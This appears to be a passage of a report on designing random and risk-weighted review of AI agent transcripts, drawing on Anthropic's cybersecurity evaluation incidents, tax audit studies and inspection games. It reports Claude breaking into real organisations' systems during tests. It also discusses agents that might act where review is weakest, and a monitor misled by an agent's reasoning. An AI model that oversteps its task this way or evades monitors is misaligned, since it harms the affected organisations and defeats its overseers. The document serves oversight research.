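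For *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. They found six runs in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. They had identified all the incidents by the day after they began, but they knew what to look for because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar incident. A random 1% sample of the runs would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six.

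Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. This search found the known incidents again and no others as severe. Like reading only the top scores, it depends on how well the first scan works. To measure what that scan missed, Anthropic could randomly sample the roughly 472 million transcripts it cleared. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no harmful transcripts, up to about 472,000 could remain among those cleared. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take a sample of three million with no harmful transcripts.

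### Evidence from tax audits

The best test of a combined design comes from tax auditing. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits suspicious returns to collect unpaid tax, and it audits a separate random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate the total amount unpaid. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether one sample could serve both purposes.

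They used past random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which the correct tax was already on record. In each simulated year, a method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works in four steps:

1. A model predicts how much unreported tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method groups returns with similar predictions into bins.
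3. It repeatedly draws a bin, with a higher chance for riskier bins, and then picks a return at random within it. Every bin can have a guaranteed minimum chance.
4. It divides each result by that return's chance of selection, as in the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

The table compares one version of this method with simpler ones. Bias is the average error of the estimated amount per return, and spread is the standard deviation of that error, both as a percentage of the true amount.

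| Method | Unreported tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest predictions, estimate from the small random part | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

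Adaptive Bin Sampling found 3.2 times as much unreported tax as the random sample, and its estimates had 1.7 times the spread. Auditing only the highest predictions brought in slightly more money. Its estimates were also the steadiest in the table, but they were steadily wrong. A team that judged them by how little they varied would have trusted the worst method. (The small biases of the random sample and the two methods at the bottom of the table are chance results, since their estimators are unbiased in theory.)

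These gains won't carry over directly to agent transcripts. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax audits found at least $200 of unreported tax, while only one transcript in 500 in the running example contains harm. Henderson and colleagues had enough positive audits to measure the trade-off between yield and precision and choose a point on it. An oversight team would find too few harmful transcripts to do the same, so it would have to set its split mostly by calculation.

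### When an agent might choose where to act

So far we have assumed that harm occurs without regard to the checks. An agent that wanted to avoid detection might act where it expected the least review, and a design that works well on average could then do badly. Inspection games, a branch of game theory that grew out of arms control in the 1960s, deal with this possibility. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) seeks an inspection scheme that ideally leads the inspected party to keep to its obligations, assuming that it would break them strategically. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies similar theory to hospitals, banks and web companies that audit how staff use personal data. In its model, the auditor also chooses the level of punishment.

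In the simplest version, undetected harm in unit i costs hᵢ, and the inspector checks that unit with probability πᵢ. If a check always finds the harm, the expected loss from harm in unit i is:

hᵢ × (1 − πᵢ)

A strategic agent picks the unit where this value is largest. The inspector therefore tries to minimize the largest value by making the values equal across units wherever the budget allows.

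Suppose 100 units could each cause harm of 10, another 100 could each cause harm of 5, and the team has 100 inspections. The team spends the first 50 on the more harmful group, which gives each unit there a 50% chance of being checked and lowers its expected loss to 5, the same as in the unchecked group. After that, the team has to lower both losses together. A unit in the second group needs twice as much extra checking for the same reduction, so about 17 of the remaining 50 inspections go to the first group and 33 to the second.

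| Split of 100 inspections | Expected loss, harm of 10 | Expected loss, harm of 5 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first group | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 and 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 67 and 33 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

*Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) introduced this procedure for large problems such as assigning air marshals to flights. The algorithm starts with the most attractive target and raises its coverage until a second target is equally attractive, then raises both together, and so on. Targets that never become as attractive as the covered ones get no coverage. With 50 inspections or fewer, the second group in the example would get none.

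If each inspection has only a 0.7 probability of finding harm that is present, the expected loss is hᵢ × (1 − 0.7πᵢ), and the best split moves to about 81 and 19, with a worst-case expected loss of 4.3. Weaker detection is therefore a reason to concentrate inspections further on the units where harm would be worst.

For transcripts, this theory supports weighting review by the damage an agent could do rather than by a risk score. If every episode would do equal damage and an agent could act in any window, equal losses require giving every window the same chance of review, as the uniform check does. In the running example, a five-window episode in the least-covered part of the collection has a 4.9% chance of discovery under the uniform check, 3.0% under the combined design, 1.3% under the risk-weighted design and none under top scores only. Where possible damage varies, the team should review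 more of the runs that could do the most, such as those with access to customer data. The team can judge possible damage from the permissions the company granted, which don't depend on what the agent then does.

However, Anthropic found no sign that Claude tried to evade oversight in the incidents it analysed. Risk scores are still worth using against careless or overeager agents. The worst-case calculation is mainly a reason to keep the random part of the sample reasonably large.

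### What a team can reveal about its checks

Random selection protects a team only if nobody can predict which windows will be selected. Kiekintveld and colleagues explain that a fixed, observable schedule is a liability, but that an inspector is never worse off for publicly committing to the best random schedule. A company could therefore publish its review rates and keep the selected windows secret.

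*Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources* (McCann and Dahan, 2025) finds that an inspector gains nothing by hiding how well its equipment detects contraband. In the paper's game, smugglers spread items over locations of limited capacity, and a given scanner or dog team has the same chance of detecting each item at the location it checks. A monitor that recognises one kind of harm and misses another doesn't meet this assumption, so the result doesn't justify publishing the monitor's blind spots.

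An inspected party can also benefit from counting how many inspections remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) examines an inspector who spreads a fixed number of visits over a longer series of periods while the other side keeps count. If the inspector can commit to the optimal random strategy, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. A team that checks agents while they work would do well to avoid a small, known quota per run. An agent can't keep count in this way when the team reviews finished transcripts, because the team draws the windows after the agent has acted.

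Changing the rates in response to what agents report may not help much either. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies people who may make false claims to get a benefit. A false claim is worth the payment minus the audit probability times the penalty. To keep any false claim from being worth more than $500, an agency has to audit 25% of claims for a $1,000 benefit with a $2,000 penalty, and 62.5% of claims for a $3,000 benefit with a $4,000 penalty. Under the paper's assumptions, including that no single applicant can noticeably change the mix of claims, an agency that adjusts its rates to that mix does no better than one that fixes them in advance. This result is about responding to claims, so it isn't evidence against following up confirmed finds.

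Das and colleagues assume that an applicant who expects an audit has no reason to lie, because the penalty is at least as large as the payment. It is unclear what penalty would deter an AI agent. A company can shut it down or retrain it, but there is little evidence on whether that prospect affects what an agent does. The case for equalising losses doesn't depend on deterrence, because equalising them limits the expected damage from an agent that takes harmful actions anyway.

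### A combined design, step by step

No published study appears to have tested a full combined design on agent transcripts. Evidence from AI systems supports some of its parts, while others rest on sampling theory, ecology or the tax study. The numbers below are for the running example.

1. Build a complete frame. The team lists every stored transcript and checks the list against an independent record. AI developers' experience supports this step strongly. To find the runs for its first review, Anthropic relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

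2. Set a random floor. The team draws 12,000 windows at random from outside the top 1% and reads all of them, even if an early find looks more interesting. The case for this step comes from sampling theory and the tax study. METR has also drawn agent runs at random, but nobody appears to have measured how much harm a floor finds that AI monitors miss.

3. Add a risk-weighted share. The team reads every fifth window of the top 1%, or two in five if reviewers are unreliable, and gives extra weight to runs with dangerous permissions. There is good evidence that scores can concentrate harm, including from Anthropic's self-assessments and Pinterest's daily samples. Weighting by permissions rests on inspection games alone.

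4. Confirm each find. A second person or a different kind of check examines every reported harm before the team counts it. The high false positive rates of AI monitors make this necessary, but people also reject true reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes reviewers who dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, which left some of those environments in use for longer. A team can guard against this by asking for a written reason for each dismissal and rechecking a random few.

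5. Expand by preset rules. After a confirmed find, reviewers read outwards until they reach harmless windows on both sides, then check the rest of the transcript. If the find came from the random floor, the 4,000 reserved reviews go to its template. The design itself comes from ecology, and the evidence that it suits agents is indirect. Four of the six harmful runs in Anthropic's first review came from the same test, and one outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents. In that case, expanding by test would have found three more runs, and expanding by partner could have led to every incident.

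6. Record inclusion probabilities. For each window, the team saves its chance of selection at the time of the draw: 1 in 5 in the top 1% and 1 in 165 elsewhere. Finds from the reserve go on the list of incidents but stay out of the estimate. This step is standard sampling theory, and Pinterest and the tax study both show that it works with machine-made scores.

7. Include test cases. The team mixes known harmful windows into the reviewers' queue and follows each one to the final decision. AI developers already do parts of this. When Anthropic ran existing monitors on its first three incidents, one that reads agents' records after the fact would have caught two and probably missed the third, because the agent's written reasoning persuaded it that the targets were simulated. It flagged about 1% of that agent's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it. A second monitor, which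 blocks risky actions in Claude Code, did well on the incident that the first one missed but blocked only 7% of the actions in another. A test on any one of the three incidents would have given a misleading picture of both monitors.
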